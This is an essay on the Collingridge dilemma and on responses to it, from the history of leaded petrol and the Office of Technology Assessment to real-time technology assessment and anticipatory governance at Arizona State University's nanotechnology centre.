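# Real-time technology assessment and anticipatory governance as answers to the Collingridge dilemma

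## The Collingridge dilemma and technology assessment before 2002

The Collingridge dilemma, or dilemma of control, is that a new technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do, but hard to change by the time the harm is plain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Much later work on steering emerging technologies starts from it, including two proposals of the 2000s. Real-time technology assessment places social research alongside ongoing laboratory research. Anticipatory governance is a broader programme for managing technologies while people can still do so. Supporters of both accept that nobody can reliably predict what a technology will do, but argue that society need not wait for its effects before acting.

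*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the passage from Collingridge that later writers usually cite. He wrote that controlling a technology is difficult because in its early years, when people can still steer it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify holding it back. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

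The two horns of the dilemma are a lack of knowledge early in a technology's development and a lack of power later. Early on, someone may suspect a problem, and even be right, but the dilemma still applies if the suspicion is too weak to justify interfering or to stop anyone investing. Later, people may know exactly what is wrong and still be unable to change it without unacceptable expense or disruption, so more information does not help them much. Collingridge calls the process in between entrenchment: other technologies, investments and habits come to depend on a technology, until changing it means changing them too.

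### Entrenchment: the case of leaded petrol

Lead in petrol is a good example of the process, and Collingridge knew the case well. He supervised McEvoy's doctoral thesis, *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead* (1979), which explains how the dependence worked.

A petrol engine "knocks" when the fuel furthest from the spark plug overheats and detonates before the flame reaches it. Knocking wastes power and can wreck the engine. A fuel's octane number measures its resistance to knock. In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead raised that resistance more cheaply than the other additives he had discovered. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. At that point, fuel companies could have left the lead out.

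By 1979 removing lead from petrol was difficult, if not impossible. European car makers had used leaded petrol to build small, high-compression engines, most of which needed 99-octane fuel. Refineries normally produced premium petrol of about 93 to 95 octane, and lead made up the difference. Refining 99-octane petrol directly took more crude oil and more energy, which mattered a good deal after the oil price rises of 1973. McEvoy therefore treated refineries and engines as a single system, in which keeping lead out of the air meant altering the refineries, the engines or the exhausts. He warned that simply stopping the supply of lead could be catastrophic for road transport. Alternatives to lead had also faded. In 1921 Midgley had driven a car on a blend with 30% alcohol to show fellow engineers that it worked, though alcohol was expensive. McEvoy briefly considered alcohol and dismissed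 it as impractical.

*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter for the European Environment Agency, recounts how the United States removed lead from petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency issued rules in 1973 to cut lead in stages. The agency estimated that the cuts would require an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while the industry put the figure at a million in a full-page advertisement. The lead producers sued and won, then lost on appeal and again at the Supreme Court. Carmakers' new need for unleaded petrol helped the regulators. General Motors had sold its lead business in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new clean-air law. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter. Even so, the phase-down ran from 1977 to 1995. Between 1976 and 1980, lead use in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood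 lead fell by 37%.

The case is a much weaker example of early ignorance. At a government conference in May 1925, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed the poisoning. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might lead to a different conclusion and urged further research. The Public Health Service never did that research. For the next forty years, according to Needleman and Gee, the lead company and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive. Needleman was not a neutral source, since the industry had fiercely attacked his own work on lead in children's teeth. But McEvoy, who had no such history, still described most of the evidence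 of harm at everyday exposures as barely circumstantial in 1979.

The ignorance lasted for half a century after the warning, which the fuel's newness alone cannot explain. Part of the explanation is who did the research. Collingridge's formula treats early ignorance as a matter of timing, but in this case independent research could probably have removed some of it, had anyone funded that research before engines and refineries were built around the fuel.

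### Why better prediction is not enough

Since the dilemma arises partly from ignorance of a technology's effects, the obvious response is to predict them better, and sometimes this works. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that many effects of a new technology run through flows of energy and material that scientists already understand. For example, they can work out what a new engine's exhaust gases will do without decades of experience with the engine. The article argues that most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years involved such effects, so a technology's effects are often easier to predict at an early stage than a strict reading of Collingridge implies.

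Harm is harder to predict when it arises through an unfamiliar mechanism. In the 1970s, for example, chemists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons, which were already in wide use, destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Effects are also harder to predict when they depend on what people do with the technology, and more laboratory science is of limited use in these cases. A more economical car makes each mile cheaper, so people drive more, and the extra driving can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. Engineers cannot determine that figure by measuring the engine, however precisely they do it. The effects of smartphones on road safety or teenagers' social lives are even harder to predict, because they depend on habits that formed only once most people had the device.

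Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argue that a technology's consequences come from co-production, in which the technology and the society around it keep changing each other. There is therefore never a finished object from which to predict the effects. Thomas Edison, who invented the phonograph, expected people to use it mainly to record the last bequests of the dying. Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon (2005), in *The Future of Technology Assessment*, mention that forecast as the sort of failure that conservative critics held against technology forecasting as a whole.

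A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Collingridge called one version of this the hedging circle and illustrated it with electricity planning. Planners regard a shortage as the more expensive mistake, so they forecast high demand and build enough power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast appears correct. A more accurate model would not break the circle, because the forecast is one of the causes of the result. Collingridge therefore tended to favour decisions that people can reverse cheaply.

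Guston and Sarewitz conclude that good decisions do not require accurate predictions. They note that nobody can predict a particular hurricane far in advance, yet building codes, land-use planning and emergency plans greatly reduce the damage. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a new technology has no long record to draw on and, unlike with hurricanes, people may disagree about whether a given effect is a harm. Preparing for a new technology therefore requires some way of finding out how it is changing, and what people think of those changes, while it is still being developed.

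### When earlier forms of assessment acted

Technology assessment is the study of how a technology may affect society, done to inform decisions about it. The idea of doing it during research is older than Collingridge's book. A 1947 report to the US government by the economist John Steelman endorsed the suggestion that social scientists work beside natural scientists "so that problems may be solved as they arise", but the United States took a different approach.

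Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* dates the first funding to fiscal year 1974. Under the law, the office was to provide "early indications" of the probable good and bad effects of technologies, which on paper addresses the lack of knowledge early on. Rodemeyer and colleagues describe how, in practice, the office took requests only from the chairs of congressional committees. It largely stopped looking far ahead after members complained that such studies had little practical value, or suspected them of preparing the way for regulation. It produced about 750 reports before Congress ended its funding in 1995. Sclove (2010), in *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, credits one report with helping the government save more than $500 million, but adds that reports often took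 two years or longer. He also objects that the office presented value judgments as neutral analysis, routinely counting effects on economic growth, for example, but not effects on work satisfaction or family life. Sclove advocates citizen panels, and he gives much weight to the office's failure to develop any way of hearing from ordinary people.

Technology assessment's separation from research was perhaps a bigger problem than its slowness. Guston and Sarewitz sum up the arrangement as "science proposes, society disposes." Researchers produced a technology, and assessors told politicians how they might respond. A study usually needed a political trigger, which tends to come when a technology is already controversial. Even a prompt and excellent report went to legislators, and the people choosing the next experiment had no particular reason to read it.

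Advice to a parliament can come earlier. In the late 1980s the Danish Board of Technology began to hold consensus conferences, in which about fifteen lay people study a subject, question experts and publish recommendations. According to Sclove, these conferences influenced the Danish parliament's decision to exclude genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme. The decision concerned research itself and came before there was much technology to entrench. It settled which work to fund but left the conduct of the funded work to the scientists.

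Research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) moved closer to the laboratory. It emerged in the late 1980s with the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence the whole human genome. Part of the project's budget paid scholars to study matters such as genetic privacy and screening, so they could work at the same time as the geneticists and without a request from a committee chair. But Guston and Sarewitz judged that ELSI findings had not fed well into either science policy or the research. They were proposing a successor to ELSI and offered little evidence of their own, relying mainly on earlier critics, one of whom had asked in 1995 whether the genome project's ELSI programme was "a missed opportunity". Their complaint is plausible as a description of how ELSI was organised, since it was funded alongside the science but nothing required geneticists to use its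 findings.

Constructive technology assessment, which Dutch researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s, aimed to influence the design of technologies. Schot and Rip, in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, describe it as a shift from assessing impacts to broadening the processes of design, development and implementation. Practitioners mapped who had a stake in a technology and where the technical work was heading. They ran small, controlled trials to find unexpected effects while changes were still easy to make, and they brought innovators and members of the public together to discuss what people wanted from the product. Social concerns could then count as design criteria, alongside cost and performance, before anything else came to depend on the design.

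Of these, this approach tackles entrenchment most directly. It has a democratic weakness, since Genus and Stirling observe that its practitioners paid most attention to firms, researchers and policy makers, and put citizens second or even third. It also works best when there is something to design. A trial needs at least a prototype, and some fields attract large sums of public money well before they have many prototypes.

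### Nanotechnology around 2001

Nanotechnology, the study, manipulation and design of materials and devices at the scale of atoms, was such a field. The US government put more than $400 million into it in fiscal year 2001 and justified the spending with promises of sweeping benefits to society. Researchers hoped for drugs that travel to the right part of the body, ultra-strong materials, better energy storage, sensors that could detect a single molecule and far larger computer memories. Few products existed, and Guston and Sarewitz called the field "embryonic".

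Bill Joy, a well-known technology entrepreneur, had already warned in *Wired* that nanotechnology would make possible machines that copy themselves and act on their own, with potentially catastrophic results. Guston and Sarewitz thought the government's promises were as excessive as Joy's fears.

This was a nearly ideal case for testing an answer to the Collingridge dilemma. Little had become entrenched, and much of the money came from public agencies, which could attach conditions to it. The dispute over genetically modified crops was recent, and the two authors thought the parties to it had lacked any satisfactory way of handling the issue until it was too late. The Office of Technology Assessment had been closed for six years.

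Nanotechnology was also a difficult case to assess. A survey of publications in 1995 had found nanotechnology researchers in many fields, with little exchange between them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* later listed nanotechnology among the weakly defined technologies. A single name covers so many activities in such a technology that rules written for it can easily miss the risks. Guston and Sarewitz conceded that the enterprise was already too big and varied for a single assessment. They also saw that the public might not take part, since people usually mobilise after a product reaches the market, and in 2001 hardly anyone outside the laboratories knew what stake they had in nanotechnology. They proposed beginning with pilot projects in a few working laboratories, without first settling whether the government or Joy was right about the future.

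## How real-time technology assessment works

Guston and Sarewitz could leave the dispute between Joy and the government open because their method does not depend on who is right. When nobody can foresee how a system will behave, they advise people to take small, informed steps, watch the results and adjust. Their example of hurricane codes illustrates only part of this, that people can prepare for an event they cannot forecast. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is a closer example. It steers the economy with slight changes in interest rates, and it can manage without an exact forecast because it keeps looking at new figures and can move rates again. Guston and Sarewitz add that managers of ecosystems increasingly treat each intervention as an experiment that they may have to revise.

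The general idea was decades old by 2002. The political scientist Charles Lindblom had described it as "muddling through", and others had called it adaptive management or sophisticated trial and error. It works only if the steps are small, someone monitors the effects, and people can correct mistakes, politically as well as practically. Guston and Sarewitz write that small steps make manageable results more likely but do not ensure them.

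### A step that cannot be reversed

The argument is weaker for one of their own examples. Some researchers hoped to build artificial cells that run on sunlight and act on their own, for uses such as cleaning up pollution. If a team released a few grams of them into a contaminated lake and the cells could multiply, a small release might become a large one. Monitoring might reveal harm within a week, but that would be of little use if nobody could collect the cells, whereas a central bank that raises rates too far can lower them again.

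A more ordinary case comes from CNS-ASU, the Arizona centre that later put the method into practice. Its *Annual Report for the Period October 1, 2007 to September 30, 2008* describes how Beth Leach, a graduate student working with the centre, considered the use of nanotechnology to purify drinking water. She noted that contaminated water is often too expensive to recover, and that a town that has refitted its waterworks for the new technology has few alternatives if the technology fails.

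Leaded petrol raises another problem for the argument, because small steps offer little protection when dependence grows faster than the damage becomes apparent. Countries came to depend on lead through mostly small steps, and no single engine or refinery committed them to it. A central bank gets new figures every month, but leaded petrol had no independent monitoring, and its harm took decades to establish.

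Real-time technology assessment is meant to allow correction earlier, while the technology is still a research plan. A chemist can decide at the bench whether an artificial cell should be able to multiply, and can easily change that decision. But at this stage there are no social effects to monitor. Assessors can observe only what researchers intend and what other people hope or fear, which is much weaker evidence than the Federal Reserve has. The method may prompt people to ask whether an irreversible step is wise, though Guston and Sarewitz give no rule for when to refuse one.

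Working this early also separates the method from constructive technology assessment, the Dutch approach that ran small trials of new products. Guston and Sarewitz keep its mapping and its dialogue between producers and consumers but drop the trials, since they want to work inside the research that comes before a product. They use opinion polls, focus groups and scenarios to find out what people value and what might happen. They put more emphasis on measuring how knowledge, perceptions and values change over time, so that assessors can improve communication and notice problems as they emerge. They also compare the new technology with older ones as well as with imagined futures. They doubt that the Dutch approach has a single standard form, so the contrast is loose. Giving up trials probably has the largest drawback of these changes, because a trial can reveal an effect that nobody had imagined,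 which a focus group usually cannot.

### The four components

The method has four components, which should run at the same time and feed into one another. Each uses established techniques, and Guston and Sarewitz claim only that the combination is new. They call the method a "mid-level methodology", meaning that it is more specific than a principle but less detailed than a recipe.

In analogical case studies, researchers use the history of earlier innovations to learn who responded to them, how and through what channels, and how people handled conflicts over their benefits. From this they develop hypotheses and a list of things to watch for in the new field. Artificial cells, for example, might be the latest in a line of medical implants that runs from prosthetics through organ transplants. Or they might belong with genetically modified organisms, which the public judged differently in medicine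 and in farming. The choice matters because the first comparison would lead researchers to look at effects on patients, and the second at effects on fields and rivers. Guston and Sarewitz say that finding appropriate analogies is the key to this work, but they do not explain how to tell a good one from a bad one.

Research program mapping draws mainly on publications. Analysts search them by computer for trends, then interview people in the field and ask them to check the maps. The maps show who is doing what, at any scale from one laboratory to a whole discipline. Analysts repeat the mapping over the years to spot gaps and new collaborations. Assessors also use the maps to decide which laboratories to approach.

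For communication and early warning, researchers analyse media coverage, study what people want from a technology and what they fear about it, and survey how they react to what they read about it. They record emotional reactions as well as knowledge and opinion, because feelings strongly influence how people judge risk. They then list the issues that could become "showstoppers" and the groups that believe they have something at stake.

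Technology assessment and choice draws on all of this. Assessors visit laboratories and use forecasts, expert opinion and their own research to write scenarios of a technology's possible effects. They then bring researchers and members of the public together to discuss the scenarios and look for ways to improve the outcome. Finally, they track any changes the discussions caused in people's thinking, policy or the research agenda.

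### From S to S′: the case of airborne zeolites

Guston and Sarewitz illustrate the method with artificial zeolites, crystals with pores a few billionths of a metre wide. Chemists can design the pores to trap particular pollutants. Early work suggested that the crystals could be released into dirty air, where they would float and remove pollutants. This would respond to public concern about air pollution, but people might also worry about breathing in the crystals.

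The paper sets out an idealised protocol in six steps but leaves the contents of the scenarios open. For zeolites, with invented scenarios, it might run as follows:

1. Assessors and a zeolite laboratory write an initial scenario, S. In S, a city releases crystals every summer and its air becomes cleaner.
2. The researchers meet members of the public, who ask what the crystals do in the lungs and where they end up. The discussion produces two alternatives. In S′ the crystals stay inside filters on factory chimneys. In S″ they still float free, but chemists design them to clump together and fall to the ground within hours.
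3. The researchers talk the alternatives over with colleagues. They may then change their research questions, choose another application or look for different customers.
4. The lay participants learn about the research and its possible uses.
5. Both groups record what they did and thought, in interviews, online surveys or diaries.
6. The assessors document whether S′ or S″ has emerged in place of S.

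Guston and Sarewitz derive a testable hypothesis from this. They predict that such discussions will lead researchers to choose what to study so as to increase the good effects of their work and reduce the bad ones.

If only the written scenario changed, that would be weak support for the hypothesis, since the second step more or less guarantees a new scenario. A change in the laboratory's work would be much stronger support, but the researchers might have dropped free-floating crystals because an experiment failed or a grant ran out. The diaries would help explain why, but they are self-reports by people who know what the assessors hope to find. A comparison with similar laboratories that held no meetings would be better evidence, but the protocol does not include one. The change also would not show that S′ was safer than S, because filters full of spent crystals could cause problems of their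 own. The hypothesis is about researchers' efforts, and their effects might not be clear for years.

CNS-ASU later reported a single case of the stronger kind of change. After a scenario workshop on devices that detect disease before symptoms appear, a graduate student began to worry about diagnosing illnesses that nobody could cure, and switched from working on an exotic disease to a more common infectious one. The report links this decision directly to the workshop.

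### The obstacles that Guston and Sarewitz expected

Guston and Sarewitz expected difficulties of scale, participation, organisation and funding. To address scale, they hoped that well-publicised successes in the pilot projects would spread. They compared this with energy efficiency and pollution prevention, which had taken several decades to become normal business practice, and imagined a similar timescale for their own method. This is a serious concession, because a technology can become thoroughly entrenched in that time. Even if the method worked, it might arrive too late for most of the field that inspired it.

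The authors suggested choosing pilots that resembled existing controversies, to attract members of the public who did not yet know they had a stake. Where that failed, they would advertise and perhaps pay people, as clinical trials do. They also expected friction between social scientists who wanted to run an assessment and laboratory scientists with other goals, although researchers at Columbia and Arizona State had so far been receptive. They knew of no American research programme with this type of assessment built in, and proposed setting aside a small percentage of a programme's budget to fund it, as the Human Genome Project had done for its ethics research.

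### The 2003 Act

Congress soon gave the idea some legal backing. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) required the national nanotechnology programme to study societal concerns and to have its large research centres address them. It also called for regular public discussions, through citizens' panels for example, and for research on societal concerns to be combined with the technical work "insofar as possible". The act also covered the cases that a policy of small steps handles worst. Its list of concerns included artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity", and it ordered a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines, and their release into nature, needed special standards or guidelines.

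Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, point out that a centre could do societal research next door to a laboratory without affecting the laboratory's work. Only the Act's requirement to integrate the two kinds of research went further, and they knew of no earlier federal programme that had integrated societal research with the development of a technology. The Act also required the programme to speed up the deployment of nanotechnology in the private sector, and Congress did not say which aim should take priority. A House committee voted down an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the money for societal research, or about $185 million of the $3.7 billion that the Act authorised over four years.

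In *Nanotechnology*, an essay in a student magazine at Arizona State University, Pirtle (2006) described the early results as patchy. Many nanotechnology centres had a committee on societal implications, but the committees set their own agendas and had no systematic links with one another.

### The Arizona centre

In 2004 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for a centre to study nanotechnology in society. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, recalls that the NSF first planned a single centre at about $13 million. It then divided the money, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State University and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, for 2005 to 2010. The network also included two smaller projects at Harvard and South Carolina, and received $14.3 million in total, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study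 societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006). That was less than a tenth of what the defeated amendment would have reserved, though the government also funded other research of this kind.

Guston directed the Arizona centre, and Sarewitz was among its leaders. The smaller budget did not remove any of their four assessment programmes, but it eliminated two of their four planned research themes, one on equity and political economy and the other on environmental health and safety. Equity later returned in a revised form. Environmental health and safety had not returned by 2010, although the worry about inhaling zeolites falls under it.

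The four programmes do not quite match the four components of 2002:

| Component in 2002 | Programme in Arizona | Work by 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical case studies | No separate programme | Some use of history within other projects, such as cochlear implants as a precedent for brain implants |
| Research program mapping | Research and Innovation Systems Analysis | Databases of 1.1 million articles and 61,000 patents |
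| Communication and early warning | Public Opinion and Values | Surveys of 1,015 members of the public and 363 scientists; media research just starting |
| Technology assessment and choice: scenarios and public discussion | Anticipation and Deliberation | Short descriptions of future products; a national citizens' forum |
| Technology assessment and choice: tracking the effects | Reflexivity and Integration | Yearly interviews with scientists; studies inside laboratories |

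History was no longer a component, and tracking the effects on researchers grew from one task among several into a programme. This change was sensible because the 2002 hypothesis depends heavily on showing that researchers did something differently, but it left the centre with fewer resources for choosing analogies well.

The programmes used one another's results, as Guston and Sarewitz had intended. For example, the list of leading scientists for the opinion survey came from the mapping team's database of publications. The mapping also provided a check on hype. Brain implants were often the subject of exciting claims, but the team found little published work on them and a great deal on imaging the structures of the brain.

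The surveys supported the fear about participation. In 2007 about a quarter of Americans had never heard of nanotechnology, the same share as in 2004, and only about 12% felt even somewhat informed. The scientists expected more benefits than the public did but were also more worried about pollution and new health problems. This complicates the early-warning component, which relies mainly on public attitudes to detect trouble. The National Science Foundation later gave the centre $6.5 million for another five years, as ASU News reported in *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*.

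By then the centre had adopted "anticipatory governance" as the name for its overall aim. The name is surprising because Guston and Sarewitz had written in the 2002 paper that technological change is largely unpredictable and "thus not subject to anticipatory governance". They seem to have used the term to mean governing by forecast. Guston later separated anticipation from prediction, so his vocabulary changed more than his position did. He and Sarewitz do not mention Collingridge in the 2002 paper's text or notes, although they address his problem and share his preference for decisions that people can correct. Guston's later definition of anticipatory governance is closer to the dilemma because it refers to managing new technologies "while such management is still possible".

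## Anticipatory governance: foresight, engagement and integration in practice

In 2010, Guston defined anticipatory governance as a capacity, extending throughout society, to act on many kinds of information to manage new technologies while they can still be managed. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) repeats this definition almost word for word. *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology* (Barben, Fisher and colleagues, 2008) divided the capacity into foresight, engagement and integration. Foresight means developing and discussing several plausible futures. Engagement is two-way exchange between researchers and the public. Integration is close work between social scientists or humanists and the scientists and engineers who develop a technology.

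Governance here covers much more than government. Guston complains that debates about new technologies tend to offer only two options, going ahead or imposing a ban. He illustrates the first with the slogan of the 1933 Chicago World's Fair, "Science finds, genius invents, industry applies, man adapts", and the second with calls to halt nanotechnology research until it met safety conditions. He lists licences, liability rules, treaties, technical standards, codes of conduct and public protest as options between these extremes. He also thinks governance takes place in the laboratory, where researchers make choices about a technology long before any regulator sees it.

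Guston found little use of the term "anticipatory governance" before 2001. He suggests it may be related to "anticipatory democracy", a phrase used by the American writer Alvin Toffler. In *Future Shock*, Toffler argued that rapid technological change was alienating people from modern society, and he wanted many more of them to help steer it. Guston says his own meaning is not radically different.

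Guston traces the word "anticipation" to Latin roots meaning to take possession of something beforehand, and does not use it as a synonym for prediction. CNS-ASU, the Arizona centre he directed, compares anticipation to physical exercise, which prepares people for whatever happens without their having to know what it will be. This makes the idea harder to test, because a scenario that never comes true may still have prepared people well. The evidence has to come from what people do differently afterwards. Doctors can test exercise by comparing people who exercise with people who do not, but the centre's studies mostly lacked such a comparison.

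### Foresight: invented products and scenario workshops

The nanotechnology products on sale in the 2000s offered people little to discuss because, according to Guston, they gave barely a hint of the revolutionary potential that justified most of the investment. The centre's NanoFutures project therefore wrote "scenes", short descriptions of imaginary products in the style of technical sales literature. It left out any social or ethical consequences so that readers would have to work those out themselves.

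CNS-ASU began with ten scenes drawn from scientific papers, popular science and science fiction. Scientists in relevant fields met in focus groups to say whether the product in each scene was possible and whether there was a better way to do the same job. They then worked backwards from the product, listing the problems that someone would have to solve within two, five and ten years. Finally, analysts searched about 4,700 publications for keywords the scientists had suggested, to see how close each scene was to current research. The team kept six scenes and dropped the rest because they were implausible, did not suit the centre's theme of human enhancement or did not help balance the set.

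The team did this checking to stop people from avoiding a discussion by saying that the technology would never happen. In April 2008 it put the scenes on a website where visitors could edit and discuss them. Within days the team had received several enthusiastic emails, mostly from academics and professionals in related fields. The emails are evidence of interest, but little evidence that the scenes helped anyone prepare.

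The scientists could also vouch only for the engineering, since they had no special knowledge of whether people would want a product or whether a government would allow it. The centre came to think that the concept of plausibility was underdeveloped, and in 2009 it held an international workshop on the subject.

The scenario workshops involved working scientists more directly. One workshop in November 2007 considered a "doc-in-a-box", a tabletop device that would scan a little blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before the patient felt ill. Over two days, members of the laboratory developing it and outsiders explored four possible futures. They discussed who could afford the device, who would see the results and what would happen if doctors could detect more diseases than they could treat. They also noted that the device's first use might determine later ones, which is how entrenchment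 begins.

Guston later wrote that the workshop changed the research focus of the scientists involved, but the centre's report describes only one change of topic, that of the graduate student who moved to infectious disease. CNS-ASU also gives a second account of her decision, in which she moves because infectious disease seems closer to her own values and society's. The disease she gives up in this account is Alzheimer's, which hardly fits the "exotic" disease of the first.

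The centre reported this less than a year after the workshop and had no comparison laboratory. It is also unclear whether the change was an improvement, because if the disease was Alzheimer's, early diagnosis might have helped other researchers find a treatment. The workshop does seem to have made one scientist think hard about the purpose of her work, which is roughly what foresight is meant to do.

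### Engagement: the National Citizens' Technology Forum

The centre's largest attempt at engagement was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, which adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much larger country. Its subject was human enhancement, the use of nanotechnology and related fields to extend people's abilities. Organisers advertised for volunteers in Durham (New Hampshire), Atlanta, Madison, Golden (Colorado), Tempe and Berkeley. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011) report in *Beyond Engagement Exercises* that 86 people took part and 74 completed the whole process.

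Participants first received a 61-page background document. Each group then met for a weekend to discuss it and raise concerns. Over the following weeks, all six groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they chose questions and put them to five experts. On a second weekend, each group agreed on its own recommendations.

CNS-ASU did not ask the groups to reach a national consensus, but their reports overlapped a good deal:

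| Recommendation or concern | Groups, out of six |
|---|---|
| Effective regulation | 6 |
| Keeping the public informed | 6 |
| Fair access to enhancements | 5 |
| Funding the treatment of disease before enhancement | 5 |
| Careful monitoring and international safety standards | 5 |
| A formal role for ethics in decisions | 4 |
| Testing for environmental effects | 3 |

Surveys before and after the forum indicated that more participants held an opinion at the end. They often saw greater risks than before and favoured more cautious policies. Even so, 46% thought the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the risks, while 28% thought the opposite. Participants had doubted from the start that they could contribute to decisions about science and technology, and they doubted it even more afterwards.

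According to Powell and colleagues, 352 people were surveyed, so the organisers could have compared the participants with 266 people who did not take part. The centre's report includes no such comparison. Its results also date from within a few months of the forum, so they cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

The online sessions attracted the most criticism. Powell and colleagues draw on the 13 surviving recordings of interviews with the Madison group. All 13 people said they had felt heard and comfortable in person, but only five said so without reservation about the online sessions, where participants had to take turns to post comments. One pointed out that nobody could take over a discussion while being "only chat-active one-sixth of the time". Delborne, who had helped to run the Madison group, led a separate analysis that found the online discussions lacked coherence, gave participants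 little control and did not engage them much.

Control of the agenda was a more serious problem. According to CNS-ASU, the participants controlled it because they could raise any concerns they liked on the first weekend. But in two of the online sessions, participants from across the six groups posted more than 40 comments and questions about environmental, health and safety risks, such as how factory workers might come into contact with tiny particles. Moderators repeatedly told them these subjects were too broad or off topic. A Native American participant from Tempe asked how tribes could make themselves heard if they did not want nanotechnology in their hospitals, and later gave up trying to explain.

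A forum meant to find out what worries the public will work badly if moderators exclude worries that the organisers did not expect, although a forum does need a subject and most of the enhancements under discussion did not exist yet. The centre had already dropped its own research theme on environmental health and safety for lack of money, so the forum might have helped it find out what it was missing.

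The forum also took more than 40 hours of each participant's time, over two full weekends and nine evenings in a month. Those who finished received $500. Guston accepts that concerns about this burden and the online sessions are reasonable, but he describes the participants as a representative selection of citizens. Powell, Colin and colleagues (2010), however, found in *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* that they were better educated, richer and more liberal than the American public. The time required may be part of the reason, since not everyone can spare that much.

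Only one of the 13 participants in the Madison forum thought its report would have an impact, and most saw the event mainly as a research project. The organisers presented the results to policymakers, researchers and journalists in Washington later that year. Powell, Delborne and Colin knew of no attempt to find out whether this had affected policy.

In *The National Citizens' Technology Forum*, Philbrick and Barandiaran (2009), both members of the centre's forum team, call the event a proof of concept and the first nationwide consensus conference in the United States. Their claim is fair if the concept is that Americans in distant places can discuss a difficult technology and agree on recommendations. It does not cover influence on decisions, which a later forum in Phoenix addressed more directly. More than 70 residents met there in 2017 to discuss extreme weather, while local and state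 decision-makers moved among the tables (*Need Public Policy for Human Gene Editing, Heatwaves, or Asteroids?*, Issues in Science and Technology).

### Integration: social scientists in the laboratory

The 2003 nanotechnology act called for integration without defining it. Erik Fisher, who led the Arizona centre's work on integration, had developed an approach called midstream modulation. In this metaphor, funding decisions are upstream, decisions about sale and regulation are downstream, and the daily work of research is midstream. Researchers constantly make small choices about what to make and how. A social scientist who joins them can ask about these choices and bring in wider considerations while the work can still change. Traditional studies of laboratory life aim to observe and explain research, whereas midstream modulation is also meant to influence it.

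Fisher first tried it in a single laboratory for his 2006 doctoral thesis. He then joined a group at Arizona State University led by the biophysicist Stuart Lindsay. The group had a $1.1 million grant to find out whether DNA could make complex electronic and light-handling structures assemble themselves. CNS-ASU describes Fisher as an observer, a facilitator and a member of the group. He attended its meetings and got to know the four lead scientists and their 14 colleagues.

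In April 2008 Fisher organised a workshop on how the group's research related to public values. Specialists in energy, policy and values spoke to the scientists, and a visitor from the Loka Institute described what interest citizens might have in decisions about science. Some senior scientists said afterwards that the workshop had given them "useful" or even "breakthrough" ideas. The graduate students said it had shown them new practical applications for their work, and they wanted to hear their professors talk about such things more often. The group asked for similar meetings every quarter.

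The scientists evidently found the workshop worthwhile, but their comments were preliminary and made to its organisers. The centre did not report that anyone had changed an experiment as a result, and there was no comparison group. A "breakthrough" idea might also be just a better way to reach an existing goal, whereas integration is partly meant to make researchers question their goals.

The centre's yearly interviews provide broader but equally tentative evidence. In 2007 senior scientists and graduate students knew the centre well and reported that their knowledge had changed and their practices were beginning to change. Junior faculty and postdoctoral researchers were less familiar with the centre and less involved. The centre does not explain the difference, but they may have felt they had less time to spare. Scientists who were already interested in such questions may also have chosen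 to work with the centre, so the interviews cannot establish how much it influenced them.

Fisher wanted to repeat his approach in many laboratories. The National Science Foundation rejected his first proposal despite good reviews, but by 2010 the Socio-Technical Integration Research project was under way. It trained ten doctoral students to carry out 20 laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that scientists typically became more aware of the wider setting of their work, that laboratories changed some of their practices and that contact continued after the studies. These results are better evidence than a single case, because the personality of one visiting researcher or the openness of one laboratory could not easily explain them. But Guston does not say how many of the laboratories changed, how long the changes lasted or whether the project compared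 them with similar laboratories that had no visiting researcher.

### Why the three have to work together

Barben and colleagues hold that a society cannot build foresight, engagement and integration separately. They call building them together "ensemble-ization", borrowing a term for the way large research projects bring together people, instruments and techniques. Guston explains that each capacity depends on another. Citizens need foresight to provide several pictures of the future for them to discuss. Scenario writers need integration to provide scientists who will work closely with them. Social scientists in a laboratory need engagement to learn what the public values, or they may bring in their own opinions instead.

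The centre did connect its projects in this way. The doc-in-a-box workshop and the citizens' forum each used one of the NanoFutures scenes. Guston's other example is a graduate course that two of the centre's researchers ran with Phoenix's planning department. Students wrote scenarios of urban development, consulted residents in their neighbourhoods and considered what nanotechnology might contribute. Unlike the national forum, this work fed into a decision the city had to make, because state law required it to produce a long-term plan. Guston says the city found the help valuable, but does not say what the students' work changed in the plan.

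The argument for combining the capacities is sensible, but it rests mainly on one centre's experience, and nobody compared a combined programme with separate ones. Combining them can also spread a mistake from one to another. The centre chose its scenes to suit the theme of human enhancement, and the forum took up the same theme. Some participants complained that the background material was too futuristic and barely mentioned the risks of products already on sale. One said there were more immediate problems than "if our brains are going to be hooked up to wires".

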